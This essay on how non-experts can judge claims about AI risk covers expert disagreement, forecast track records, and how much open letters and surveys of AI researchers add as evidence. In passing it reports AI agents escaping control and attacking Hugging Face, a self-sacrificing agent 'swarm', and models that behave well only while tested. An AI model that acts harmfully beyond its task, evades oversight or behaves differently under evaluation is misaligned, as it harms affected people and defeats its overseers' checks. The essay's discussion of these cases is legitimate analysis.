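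His 14-day rule is more definite. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one of its most advanced) to improve future models. A breach would be clear-cut, but outsiders would need the company's records to detect it. The company also said that it delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The post also notes that Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The two statements agree, which is mildly reassuring, but both come from Anthropic.

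February's argument against unilateral commitments does not strictly contradict November's unilateral delay, because a company can hold back on one occasion and still refuse to commit to doing so in advance. But the delay does show that competition had not made restraint impossible.

Versions of the policy itself, at least, are easy to compare, because Anthropic keeps a dated public log of its changes. Version 3.4 took effect in July. In April, Anthropic recorded in the log that it had launched some ambitious research projects it had set as a goal, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Readers can compare the old and new goals to see whether they are getting harder or easier.

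### Comparing two statements from one company

Amodei's September essay says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that the main cause is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In the same month, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, a technical report on a new model. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. The chief executive's claim seems at first to contradict his own company's measurements.

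Some simple arithmetic helps here. Let *r* be how many times faster progress has become, and let *s* be the share of the increase that AI caused. Then AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to

1 + *s*(*r* − 1)

The system card says, in effect, that this figure has not stayed at 2 or above. Amodei's "primarily" implies that *s* is more than one half. Suppose that progress has become 1.8 times as fast and that AI caused three quarters of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.6 times what it was, well short of a doubling. With the total speedup of 1.8, a year's progress would take less than seven months, which many people would call drastic. Both statements are true on these figures.

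A speed-up that began in the summer would also have had little time to count as "sustained" by September, and Amodei was writing about AI in general, whereas a system card presumably reports on the company's own work. So the two statements don't strictly conflict, but together they rule out one natural reading of the essay, that AI had already made Anthropic's progress several times faster for a sustained period.

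In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. This fits both statements well. The test is imperfect because the pace may have risen since September and METR may have measured something different from what the system card did.

Other claims about the same subject look harder to reconcile. Scientific American reports Anthropic's statement that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago, but more code need not mean proportionally better models. The company also said of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "We are not there yet", while Amodei wrote in September that it was starting to happen. Both statements can be true if the first refers to AI that builds its successor without human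 help and the second to AI that helps humans work faster.

A reader who reinterprets words too freely can reconcile almost any two statements, and Sperber and colleagues describe people doing this for religious leaders and gurus. It helps to ask whether the interpretation would have seemed plausible before the conflict came up. "Drastically" can easily mean "by 80%", but if Amodei had written "ten times faster", no fair reading would have removed the conflict.

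### When coherence misleads

According to Sperber and colleagues, followers of an admired authority often accept ideas they only half understand and leave it to the authority to say what the ideas mean. OpenAI calls Astra "our most aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that a system does what its developers or users intend. But a listener who can't name anything an aligned model would never do may well repeat OpenAI's claim without believing anything in particular.

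A false story can also be coherent. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, argues that a story in which each event leads naturally to the next can seem inevitable, even though someone could write an equally coherent story with a different ending. The post criticizes well-known warnings on these grounds, mainly *AI 2027*, a scenario backed by forecasting models, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

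Probability theory supports part of this complaint. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 33% chance of coming true. Yet each added step may make the story more vivid and easier to believe. The same arithmetic applies to reassuring stories in which companies find each problem and fix it in time. But it does not refute a warning that allows for many routes to disaster. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, there is a 27% chance that at least one does.

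True claims can also fail the check. A reader who remembered Sol's 7.8% might reasonably have taken 62.7% for a misprint, because it conflicted with a belief that had been accurate not long before. The field changes so fast that such a conflict may only mean her information is out of date, so she should check how old it is before she blames the source.

Some warnings also sound like fiction. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*. In an earlier essay, Amodei criticised people whose warnings used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and who called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that such labels attack the speakers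 without answering their arguments. Mowshowitz is right about the labels, but the complaint about missing evidence deserves a separate answer. By September, Amodei himself was writing of a "fanatically devoted collective" of agents that sacrificed themselves for the group, which sounds like both religion and science fiction but describes a documented incident.

Simple explanations cause a different problem by making readers overconfident. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues asked laypeople to read real science articles, some written for the public and others for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgment of them. Scharrer's team calls this the easiness effect. Readers assume that because they can follow a text, they can evaluate its claims, so they underestimate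 how much they depend on experts. Popular articles may also persuade partly because they leave out objections, but that would make readers overconfident too.

The effect matters for AI because hardly anyone reads a system card in full, and most people see only a summary. A clear summary of a safety test may make them feel able to judge whether the test was good. Their judgments would be more reliable if they used the summary only to check whether a headline matches what the company reported.

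### Do arguments about AI risk need direct evidence?

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* sets a stricter standard than coherence. It asks for evidence in the sense used in evidence-based policy, meaning results that hold up when other researchers examine and repeat them. It says that many predictions of imminent AGI lack such evidence, and that the claim that AI could wipe out humanity is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. It also warns about home-made forecasting models, because a skilled Excel user can justify any decision, and advises laypeople to be very sceptical of any model without academic consensus behind it.

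It also warns against using evidence for one thing as evidence for another. Rapid progress on programming tasks, for example, need not mean rapid progress elsewhere, and developers can train models to do well on the kinds of task in a benchmark. The warning applies equally to assurances that rest on a safety test.

The post quotes and criticises the opposing view from the International AI Safety Report, which describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, it may be too late to act. The post correctly replies that phrases such as "impending risk" are emotive when the evidence is limited, but governments still face the dilemma.

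A commenter under the post gives a better reply, arguing that governments that do nothing have also made a decision, and that a lack of rigorous evidence doesn't make that decision evidence-based. The post's author answers that the real alternative is to spend the money on a cause with good evidence behind it. But the commenter points out that strong evidence that one cause does some good is not strong evidence that it does more good than another. The commenter agrees that people should discount very uncertain estimates, and thinks many who worry about AI fail to do so.

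The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the threshold for acting on a warning depends on how bad it would be to act needlessly and how bad it would be to ignore a real danger. If a precaution costs $1 and would fully prevent $1,000 of harm, a probability of harm above 0.1% is enough to justify it. If the precaution costs $200, the probability has to exceed 20%. The post supports general preparedness for digital threats, which it considers cheap, and asks for more evidence before drastic action. But as the post's author would readily point out, this reasoning lets a speaker justify almost any measure by claiming that the harm is enormous, and listeners have the least evidence for judging the probability when it is tiny.

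It is also too much to ask for direct evidence of human extinction, since nobody could collect it in time. But people can ask for evidence for each step of the argument. Many warnings assume that AI agents pursuing a goal will sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for. The Hugging Face attack, which happened after the post was written, is good evidence for that step. It is much weaker evidence that such agents could defeat every attempt to stop them.

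Amodei's view has changed with the evidence. He writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, useful evidence about some risks becomes available only once systems are fairly close to dangerous, which leaves less time to use it. He now worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of taking over the internet. The public can check whether a swarm has done this by September 2027, but if none has, that alone will not prove him wrong, because he said only that one "could be capable" of it.

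## Can a non-expert tell which speakers are competent?

A listener who has checked as much of a claim as she can still has to decide whether the speaker knows the subject. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a harder version of the problem, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which to believe. She has no opinion of her own that she would rely on and no time to become an expert.

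The public faces this problem with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. Hinton warns that AI could wipe out humanity, but LeCun dismisses the idea.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: how the experts perform in argument, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He treats credentials as a form of agreement, since a university gives degrees to people who have mastered what its own experts consider the basic methods and facts. Agreement counts for less if the experts who agree copied one another. Interests help the novice choose only if one expert has a clearly stronger motive to mislead than the other.

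A novice can't easily judge experts by their arguments. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't find out for herself whether they are true. She usually can't tell how strongly they support the conclusion either. But she may be able to learn something from an argument without following it.

Suppose two researchers debate whether a safety test would catch a model that behaves well only while being tested. A listener who understood the test could weigh the premises and accept the conclusion because of them, which Goldman calls direct justification. Another listener understands little of the debate, but she notices that one researcher answers every objection while the other answers none. The best explanation may be that the first researcher knows more, in which case that researcher is more likely to be right. She has used a judgment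 about the speakers to reach a conclusion about the test, which Goldman calls indirect justification.

He admits that this is delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Some creationists do this deliberately with a technique called the Gish gallop, named after one of them. The speaker raises so many objections so quickly that the opponent has time to answer only a few, and a listener who counts unanswered objections will pick the wrong winner. Written exchanges are safer to judge by because both sides have time to reply.

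Concessions may be a better sign than fluency. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a forum post by a PhD researcher who studies how likely AI catastrophe is, describes looking for points that one side quietly grants to the other. The researcher has the impression that many sceptics about AI risk concede a lot of the substantive claims behind the warnings, which is a large part of why the researcher takes the warnings seriously. Speakers have little reason to grant a point that helps their opponents unless it seems true to them. A non-expert still has to recognise concessions, though, and the researcher invites readers to point out any misreadings in the post.

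### Anderson's criteria and Levy's objection

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. Using global warming as her example, she argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily judge which scientists to trust. Clark's *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?* summarises her four criteria as expertise, honesty (not cherry-picking data or misrepresenting opponents), what Anderson calls epistemic responsibility (which includes submitting work to peer review and disclosing conflicts of interest), and consensus among the experts.

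Anderson proposes a hierarchy for judging expertise. A doctorate ranks above a master's degree, which ranks above a bachelor's. Active researchers rank above people who only hold a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards rank near the top. A web search is usually enough to find where someone ranks.

The ladder is a clear guide on climate change, where the people at the top overwhelmingly agree. It doesn't help a non-expert choose between Hinton and LeCun, who stand on the same rung. It also places Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree, at the bottom, although he was writing about the dangers of advanced AI long before most computer science professors took any interest. Clark notes that formal qualifications can undervalue expertise gained outside the usual academic path. Some of the people who know the arguments about AI risk best gained their knowledge that way.

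The philosopher Neil Levy raises a more general objection in *Bad Beliefs* (2022). He thinks ordinary people know well what the marks of expertise are, but anyone who wants to mislead them knows too and can imitate the marks. Opponents of climate science set up a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose reports had the same format and sections as those of the official Intergovernmental Panel. A small number of right-wing doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians. When it condemned gender reassignment surgery, many people took the statement for the view of the profession, though the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics views the surgery far more positively. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals.

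Such imitations mislead some people and make everyone else less willing to trust the originals, which is why Levy speaks of epistemic pollution. He doubts it is fair to expect laypeople to find the real experts in these conditions.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that the criteria would fail even without imitation, because applying them takes expertise. To judge a consensus, for example, a novice has to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other, which varies by field. Philosophers call an expert who judges questions in someone else's field an epistemic trespasser, and they regard such judgments as unreliable. Levy says that a novice who picks the winner of an expert dispute does the same thing with less training. He grants that people use credentials and the other criteria, but says they use them to extend trust they already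 have. For example, someone will trust a professor she has never heard of if she already trusts universities, but not if she thinks they are corrupt.

This is convincing for old, polarised disputes, in which each side has its own institutions and has had decades to prepare its answers, but less so for AI. Levy argues that track records rarely settle disputes because those with a clear record tend to end, leaving the ones in which the record doesn't help. But many forecasts about AI have come due only in the past few years, and most of the public has never looked at them.

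Imitation also seems a smaller problem here so far. AI companies publish reports that look like scientific papers but have not been peer reviewed, yet the best-known people on both sides have real credentials. A listener needs to know which subjects those credentials cover.

### Which expertise bears on which claim

People who build AI models know how to make them more capable. Security testers know how to get a model to do what its developer tried to prevent, forecasters know how to turn evidence into probabilities, and economists know how employers and workers have responded to earlier technologies. Someone who excels at one of these may be no better than a well-read layperson at another.

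In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, since AI would obviously do the job better within five years. He knew more than almost anyone about what neural networks could do with images. But the demand for radiologists also depended on the rest of their work, on who is liable for a missed tumour, and on how many more scans doctors order when scans become cheaper. Ten years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. This doesn't show that Hinton is wrong about extinction, but his authority on neural networks did not carry over to a question about hospitals, and extinction is further from his field than radiology was.

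LeCun relies on the same prize, the Turing Award, when he reassures people about AI. His work on image recognition gave him no experience of controlling a system smarter than its makers, and neither Hinton nor anyone else has any. If a listener cites Hinton's award to support a warning, someone will probably cite LeCun's in reply.

Dario Amodei and Daron Acemoglu each have only part of the expertise needed to predict how AI will affect jobs. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Acemoglu, an economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise total factor productivity (what an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. These estimates measure different things, but it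 is hard to imagine both being right. Amodei sees models months before the public does but has no special training in how labour markets adjust. Acemoglu has that training, but his estimate depends on how many tasks AI can profitably take over, and for that he used studies of the AI available at the time. It seems reasonable to give Amodei more weight on what the models will be able to do and Acemoglu more weight on what would follow from it, which means not relying on either man's overall estimate.

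Security testing has a similar limit. A tester who gets past a model's safeguards has proved that it can be done. Estimating how many criminals would try this, and how much damage they would do, requires knowledge of criminals that the test doesn't provide.

Many safety claims have no single author whose credentials a listener could look up. Clark notes that one paper from the Large Hadron Collider has 2,926 authors, and that checking each member of a large team is impossible. A developer's report on a new model is also the work of many people, so the fame of the chief executive who presents it is weak evidence of the quality of the tests. Clark suggests considering how such a group works as well as who belongs to it. A listener might ask whether the people who ran an AI company's tests could have delayed the release.

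Levy (2023), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling*, advises listeners to be wary of individuals who lack relevant expertise but quickly offer opinions on each new topic in the news. Someone who spoke as an authority on viruses in 2020 and on AI in 2026 could be one of the few people with expertise in both, but that isn't the most likely explanation.

### Is anyone an expert on an unprecedented risk?

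People become experts by making judgments and finding out which were wrong. Nobody can do this with estimates of human extinction risk, so some critics of AI warnings say an AI researcher's estimate deserves no more weight than anybody else's.

Levy discusses a milder case of the same difficulty. He did not know whether governments were right to impose lockdowns in 2020. He thinks a scientific consensus is reliable only once every relevant discipline has tested it over a long period. Climate science has been tested this way, but the pandemic was too recent for that. Lockdowns also raised questions about economics and mental health, which are outside epidemiologists' expertise. The dispute about AI catastrophe looks even less mature, since it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

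Levy thought that almost everyone would still do better to defer than to dissent, even though dissent might help the community by testing the emerging view. An expert with poor evidence may be unreliable, but a layperson with the same evidence and less practice in reading it is probably even less reliable.

Goldman distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". An expert in the strong sense has largely true beliefs about the main questions of a field, while an expert in the weak sense need only know the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it. At most one side of the dispute over whether AI is likely to wipe out humanity can have strong experts, and possibly neither does. Both sides have weak experts, who can still tell a listener which objections have good answers and which points are unsettled.

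*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* finds that even weak experts are hard to pick out. AI safety researchers know the arguments, but many chose the field because they were already worried, and working in it may have biased them further. Other AI researchers have no such history, but they often attack arguments they clearly haven't thought through. The author would be most impressed by somebody who has relevant expertise, has plainly considered the other side and disagrees with close colleagues. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who agreed with him would hardly count. This seems a better filter than prizes, though applying it takes hours of reading.

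### What makes a forecast checkable

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer today may become one that anyone can answer later. In 2000, for example, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. The novice can draw the same conclusion, with somewhat less certainty, about the people that astronomer trains.

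A good test of competence names a date and an event that outsiders can observe. Levy cites the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had argued for invading Iraq because of its supposed weapons of mass destruction. When searchers found none in the first five weeks, he asked for five months and wrote that if nothing turned up by then, "we will have a credibility problem". The searchers still found none. Levy adds that forecasts this clear are the exception.

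Some predictions about AI are specific enough for a non-expert to check. In early 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected AI to advance more smoothly, recorded their predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their AI systems had achieved gold-medal scores.

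Yudkowsky gave the event a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 16/8 = 2. A listener who had considered them equally good at such questions should now give odds of 2 to 1 that Yudkowsky is the better guide. Had the AIs failed, the ratio would have been 84/92, or about 0.9, which barely favours Christiano. One forecast rarely shows which of two informed people is the better guide, but five independent results like this one, all favouring the same person, would multiply to 32 to 1.

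A good record on other subjects was little help. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the AI experts gave the same gold medal a chance of about 9%. The superforecasters, so named for their excellent predictions about world events, gave it about 2%.

The institute has since asked a panel of experts for regular forecasts about AI. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best score to be 14%, but the best system reached 33%. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It fixes the panel and the questions in advance, so nobody can drop inaccurate forecasts afterwards. Listeners can't infer much from a programming score about how soon AI will change the economy, let alone how dangerous it will be, but the result gives them some reason to doubt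 reassurances that depend on AI improving slowly.

### How people select forecasts afterwards

If 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right. Those 31 can truthfully advertise a perfect record, and journalists will call them rather than the others. To tell whether a record reflects skill, a listener has to ask how many people tried and what else the speaker predicted. Luck is a less plausible explanation when the question had many possible answers, as when engineers worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon.

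Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, owes part of his reputation to a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which readers later praised for how much it got right. He published it before the events it predicted, so it is real evidence of his skill at forecasting. But most people heard of it only because it had turned out well, and nobody has counted the equally detailed essays that turned out badly.

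*AI 2027* is a better test, because it was famous before its predictions came due. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025. Progress on the measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In the scenario, AI agents solved 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of 2025, but the best real agents reached about 75%. If the slower pace continued, a development two years away in the scenario would take about three. These results weaken both the view that the scenario was fantasy and the view that it was a timetable. The project graded its own predictions, so some caution is needed, but the predictions are public and anyone can grade them again.

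Critics can also be selective about which of a speaker's predictions they cite. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people who worry about AI give too much weight to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, because his record is mixed at best. Garfinkel noted that at about the age of 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought his own small team would probably build an AI beyond human level around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a single project to leap ahead suddenly without much computing power.

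In the replies, defenders complained that Garfinkel had listed Yudkowsky's failed predictions and left out his successful ones. They said that Yudkowsky had long since disowned what he believed at 20, and that he had taken advanced AI seriously when hardly anyone else did. The complaint about the early views seems fair, since few people would want to be judged on what they thought at that age. The 2008 debate is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky was nearly 30 by then, his view of sudden progress was central to his case for alarm, and the leading models have since come from several large companies with enormous data centres. A complete record would also include the Olympiad forecast, which Garfinkel could not have counted in 2022. Overall, Yudkowsky seems to have been unusually good at seeing which subject would matter but too confident about how events would unfold, which is a reason to listen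 to his arguments and to discount his probabilities.

### Sceptics who were wrong and sceptics who were right

LeCun made one of the best-known failed predictions about language models. In January 2022 he said that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it. Chatbots were answering questions about this correctly within about a year.

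Like the superforecasters, the economist Bryan Caplan had an excellent record on other subjects, having won every public bet he had settled. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams in January 2023, he bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams before 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of predictions, with dates attached, about robots, self-driving cars and AI. He has graded them in public every January since. He expected self-driving cars to spread far more slowly than their makers promised, and he was largely right.

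The predictions of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the most quoted AI sceptic, show how much wording affects whether a claim can be checked. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 came out a year later, and most people would say there had been no wall, but the title gives no date or measure, so Marcus can say the wall still lies ahead. His predictions for 2024 were easier to check. He expected that GPT-5 would not come out that year, or would be disappointing, and that nobody would find a reliable way to stop chatbots making things up. Both predictions held. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and models continued to invent facts. However, OpenAI's o1, which appeared in autumn 2024, was a large advance in mathematics, and a strict judge might count that slightly against him.

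Forecasts that nothing dramatic will happen also tend to be right over short periods. A person who said every January that human-level AI would not arrive that year would have a good record without knowing anything about AI, and would be wrong only in the year it arrived, when the forecast mattered. An uneventful year doesn't disprove a warning that disaster is possible, either.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

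Almost everything in these records concerns what AI systems can do and when. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* divides the danger into two parts, which makes it easier to see how much such a record can support.

P(catastrophe) = P(human-level AI arrives) × P(catastrophe | human-level AI arrives)

The author puts the chance of human-level AI arriving within 10 to 40 years at 5% to 95%, and the chance of catastrophe once it has arrived at 0.1% to 95%. Multiplying the two low figures together, and the two high figures together, gives an overall range of 0.005% to about 90%. This range leaves out disasters caused by weaker systems.

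Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record on capabilities persuades this author that human-level AI is certain to arrive in time. The first factor becomes 1, which raises the low end of the range for catastrophe twentyfold, but the range still runs from 0.1% to 95%. Nearly all of the disagreement remains, because it is about how such systems would behave and whether people could stop them, and benchmark scores don't measure either. For the same reason, LeCun's mistake about the table is evidence against his judgment of what language models can learn, but only weak evidence that he is wrong about the danger.

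Predictions about how AI systems misbehave would be more relevant than predictions about how well they program. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a researcher and a sceptic could each have written down how likely such an escape was. Listeners could easily have compared the two estimates afterwards, and the comparison would have been better evidence of whom to believe on loss of control than many correct guesses about exam scores.

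## How much does it add when many people say the same thing?

When three experts give the same warning about an AI model, a listener has to ask how they came to agree, as well as how reliable each of them is.

Say she starts with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) that the model has a dangerous flaw, and each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the experts examined the model separately, she can multiply the three ratios:

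(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3/1

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. But perhaps only the first expert examined the model, and the other two repeated his warning because they trust him. They would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so each repetition has a ratio of 1. Her odds then rise only to 3 to 9, or 25%, even though she heard three warnings.

Independent experts will often agree because they are looking at the same facts. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it would have been less likely had the first expert been wrong. Goldman makes this point about the followers of a guru, who accept whatever he says. Their agreement adds nothing to his word, however many of them there are. A follower who sometimes catches the guru's mistakes does add something. If the second expert would repeat a correct warning 90% of the time and a mistaken one 45% of the time, his ratio is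 2, and the first two warnings together bring the listener to odds of 6 to 9, or 40%.

It can be hard to tell whether people who agree reached their views independently. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that his warning prompted a "slew of others" at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. His warning influenced when they spoke, but they may have formed their views independently, since people can hold a view for years and mention it only when a colleague does.

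Paul Christiano, whose Olympiad forecast came up earlier, was one of those who backed the warning. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and people to make it safe, so his warning is more informative than one from someone who had always expected disaster. But he presumably reads many of the same reports as Coxon, so their warnings aren't fully independent.

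### Do people notice when several sources are really one?

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested this in *The Illusion of Consensus*. Participants read several short articles about the outlook for Japan's economy, most of which agreed. For some participants, each of the agreeing articles cited its own primary source (a true consensus). For others, they all cited the same one (a false consensus). Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even when they had just said that a true consensus was more believable than a false one.

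Equal confidence is somewhat less foolish than it sounds, because if four journalists all choose to quote the same economist, that is some evidence that the economist is respected. But it is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from four economists who worked separately, and the participants accepted this in principle.

In *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022), Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes challenged this finding. They suspected that participants in the original study had doubted whether the four primary sources were independent. When they left this unclear, as the original study had, the illusion appeared again. When they made it obvious that the sources had used separate data, and added a comparison group that saw no consensus, participants gave more weight to the true consensus than to the false one. So people can take independence into account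 if somebody points it out. News stories about AI rarely point it out, so the original experiments are the better guide to how readers respond to them.

### What an open letter adds

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories that day, all of them at companies building frontier models (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them.

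If the 1,134 signatures were independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, together they would multiply a listener's odds by almost 80,000. Nobody should update that much on a letter, because the signatories all read one text and decided to sign it, rather than each investigating the matter and independently writing the same sentences.

Later signers could also see who had signed before them. There were 1,324 signatures by August 2, according to Willison, so 190 people had signed since the launch. An Anthropic employee who signed after her chief executive may have thought hard about it, but her signature is weak evidence that she did.

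A letter also leaves out the people who declined to sign. The same list of names could result from organisers approaching 2,000 employees, of whom more than half signed, or 20,000, of whom fewer than 6% did.

The signatures are good evidence for a more modest claim. More than a thousand named insiders are enough to refute the view that only outsiders and a few malcontents worry about the pace of AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* treats the letter partly this way, taking hope from how much support it could attract. That is a conclusion about politics, and the letter supports it much better than it supports any estimate of the danger. The letter itself says it is "hard to predict" how much automated research would speed up AI.

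It also matters what people signed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a request for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes it as a call for a slowdown in both its headline and its first sentence. Someone could have signed the letter while believing that no slowdown was needed yet. A reader who believes the headline will think that more than a thousand people made a demand that some of them may reject.

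### What a survey adds

A survey asks people who wouldn't have signed anything, and it reports how many didn't answer. The newest large survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has repeated it since 2016 and published the fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details.

AI Impacts emailed survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It got 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. When it asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10% and the average 18.3%. The median had been 5% in the previous round, in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents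 gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

The obvious weakness is that nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer, so the share of all invitees who put the risk at 10% or more could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. Less extreme assumptions give a narrower range. If worried researchers were half as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 68%. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 34%, which is still far too large to call a fringe.

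AI Impacts thinks its sample probably also under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on. It collected the answers in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

One set of forecasts changed greatly with the wording of the question. Researchers gave 2042 as the date by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation. The two dates should be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. AI Impacts says it is unclear why they are 56 years apart. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had no settled estimate and came up with one when asked. If so, their estimates of extinction risk may be just as sensitive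 to wording.

A large sample also tells us less about the risk itself than one might expect. Researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of ρ, then the average of *n* estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nobody has measured ρ for estimates of AI risk. Even if ρ were only 0.1, estimates from 1,580 researchers would be worth about as much as 10 independent ones, and estimates from 150 researchers about as much as 9. The other 1,430 researchers help show what researchers believe but add very little evidence about whether the belief is correct.

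Smaller surveys can be more up to date. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, though with so few people that figure could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points even if Cybernews had picked them at random. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development. This may be the same survey, with the people who wanted to stop added to those who wanted to slow down, which would explain the higher share, so a reader should check before counting it as separate evidence.

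Another approach is to let the experts influence each other on purpose. In the Delphi method, they give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning and then revise. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study that took 272 experts through three rounds of this in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The revised ratings are no longer independent, so they don't amount to 272 separate opinions. But each expert's rating may be better than her first one, because she has seen objections she hadn't thought of.

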